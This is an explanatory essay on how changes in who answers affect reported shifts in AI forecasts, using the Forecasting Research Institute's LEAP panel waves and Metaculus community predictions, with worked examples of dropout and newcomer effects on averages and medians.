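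In wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the first wave's question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists gave probabilities for levels of impact on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

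The Institute compared only people who had answered both waves, so turnover did not cause the reported change. The table shows the average level they expected.

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An increase of 0.20 is the same as moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The averages don't show that individual forecasts moved in both directions. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one.

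The increase among experts is probably too large to be chance. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, those percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. LEAP had only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the matched participants were experts. The standard error of the experts' average change is therefore about 0.06, and the increase is roughly three times that.

During the first three waves, 339 experts and 60 superforecasters joined the panel, so at most 399 people could have answered the first wave. The matched group included 264 experts and superforecasters, or at least 66% of the original respondents. If the first wave was about as large as the second, the share was closer to 79%. Some of the others may have skipped wave 8 without leaving the panel.

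Whether the absent people had differed from the start is unknown, because the Institute did not publish their first answers separately. It could fill this gap without releasing anyone's individual forecasts. Suppose the average for all experts in wave 1 was 7.80, and a fifth of them did not answer wave 8. The stayers' average was 7.86, so the absent fifth must have averaged

(7.80 − 0.8 × 7.86) / 0.2 = 7.56

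In that case, experts who expected less from AI would have been more likely to drop out. The published averages of everyone in each wave would then rise by more than the 0.20 increase among experts who stayed.

Even a difference like that would not overturn the reported increase, which measures changes in views. If a third of the experts were absent, their average expectation would need to have fallen by 0.4 levels, twice the stayers' rise, to leave the original group's average unchanged. If a fifth were absent, it would need to have fallen by 0.8. The absent experts seem more likely to have moved in the same direction by a smaller amount, because people who lose interest in a panel on AI probably follow AI news less closely.

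The experts who stayed on the panel may have changed their minds because of months of practice as well as news. The Institute could test for this by recruiting new experts from its original lists and asking them the same question in the same month. If the new experts gave lower answers than those who stayed, practice or selective dropout would be a likely cause.

Turnover also affects a wave 8 forecast that has no earlier version. Experts gave 2050 as the median year in which most LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. If a fifth of the members left each year, only about 0.5% of the 2026 panel (0.8²⁴) would still be voting in 2050, so the experts would have been predicting mostly the opinions of people the Institute has not yet recruited.

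### An open crowd on Metaculus

LEAP has a list of members, but on Metaculus anyone can start forecasting a question at any time and never return to it. The site's Community Prediction combines the forecasts of everyone who takes part, as *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, so the group behind it can change from day to day.

Suppose 100 people have forecast when a certain AI system will exist, and their dates are spread evenly from 2030 to 2050. The median is 2040. The release of a new model then prompts 50 more people to forecast, and their dates are spread evenly from 2028 to 2036. The median for all 150 is the middle of 2035, more than four years earlier, although none of the original forecasters has changed their date. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which would make the shift larger.

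This kind of turnover is probably common on questions about AI, because the events that should change forecasters' minds also bring in new forecasters. The newcomers may know something the others don't, in which case the new median could be the better prediction. It would still be wrong to report that forecasters had moved their dates four years earlier.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) avoids the problem by plotting repeated forecasts from named individuals, so the shifts are real changes of mind. It shows, for example, that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures project pushed their dates for artificial general intelligence back during 2025 and moved them earlier again in 2026. But people who publish several forecasts are usually deeply involved in the subject, so their revisions may not resemble those of a wider group of forecasters.

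Metaculus also has a group of selected Pro Forecasters. *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes a project in which Metaculus asked both this group and participants in a public tournament to forecast 30 measures of long-term progress. Asking both groups about AI would help show whether turnover had changed the public forecast, provided the same professionals answered throughout. If the public's date moved after an influx of newcomers and the professionals' date did not, turnover would be a likely explanation. But the professionals might have judged the news differently, so the best comparison is still with the public forecasters who were there before the influx.

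That comparison is difficult on Metaculus because someone who has not updated a forecast for six months may still believe it or may have forgotten about it. People who return to a question often do so because they have changed their minds, so their revisions overstate the typical change. If 20 of 100 forecasters return and move their dates earlier by an average of five years, the average change for all 100 is one year if the others still hold their old views, and five years if the others have moved just as far. Metaculus could narrow that range by asking a random sample of the other 80 whether they still believe their forecasts.
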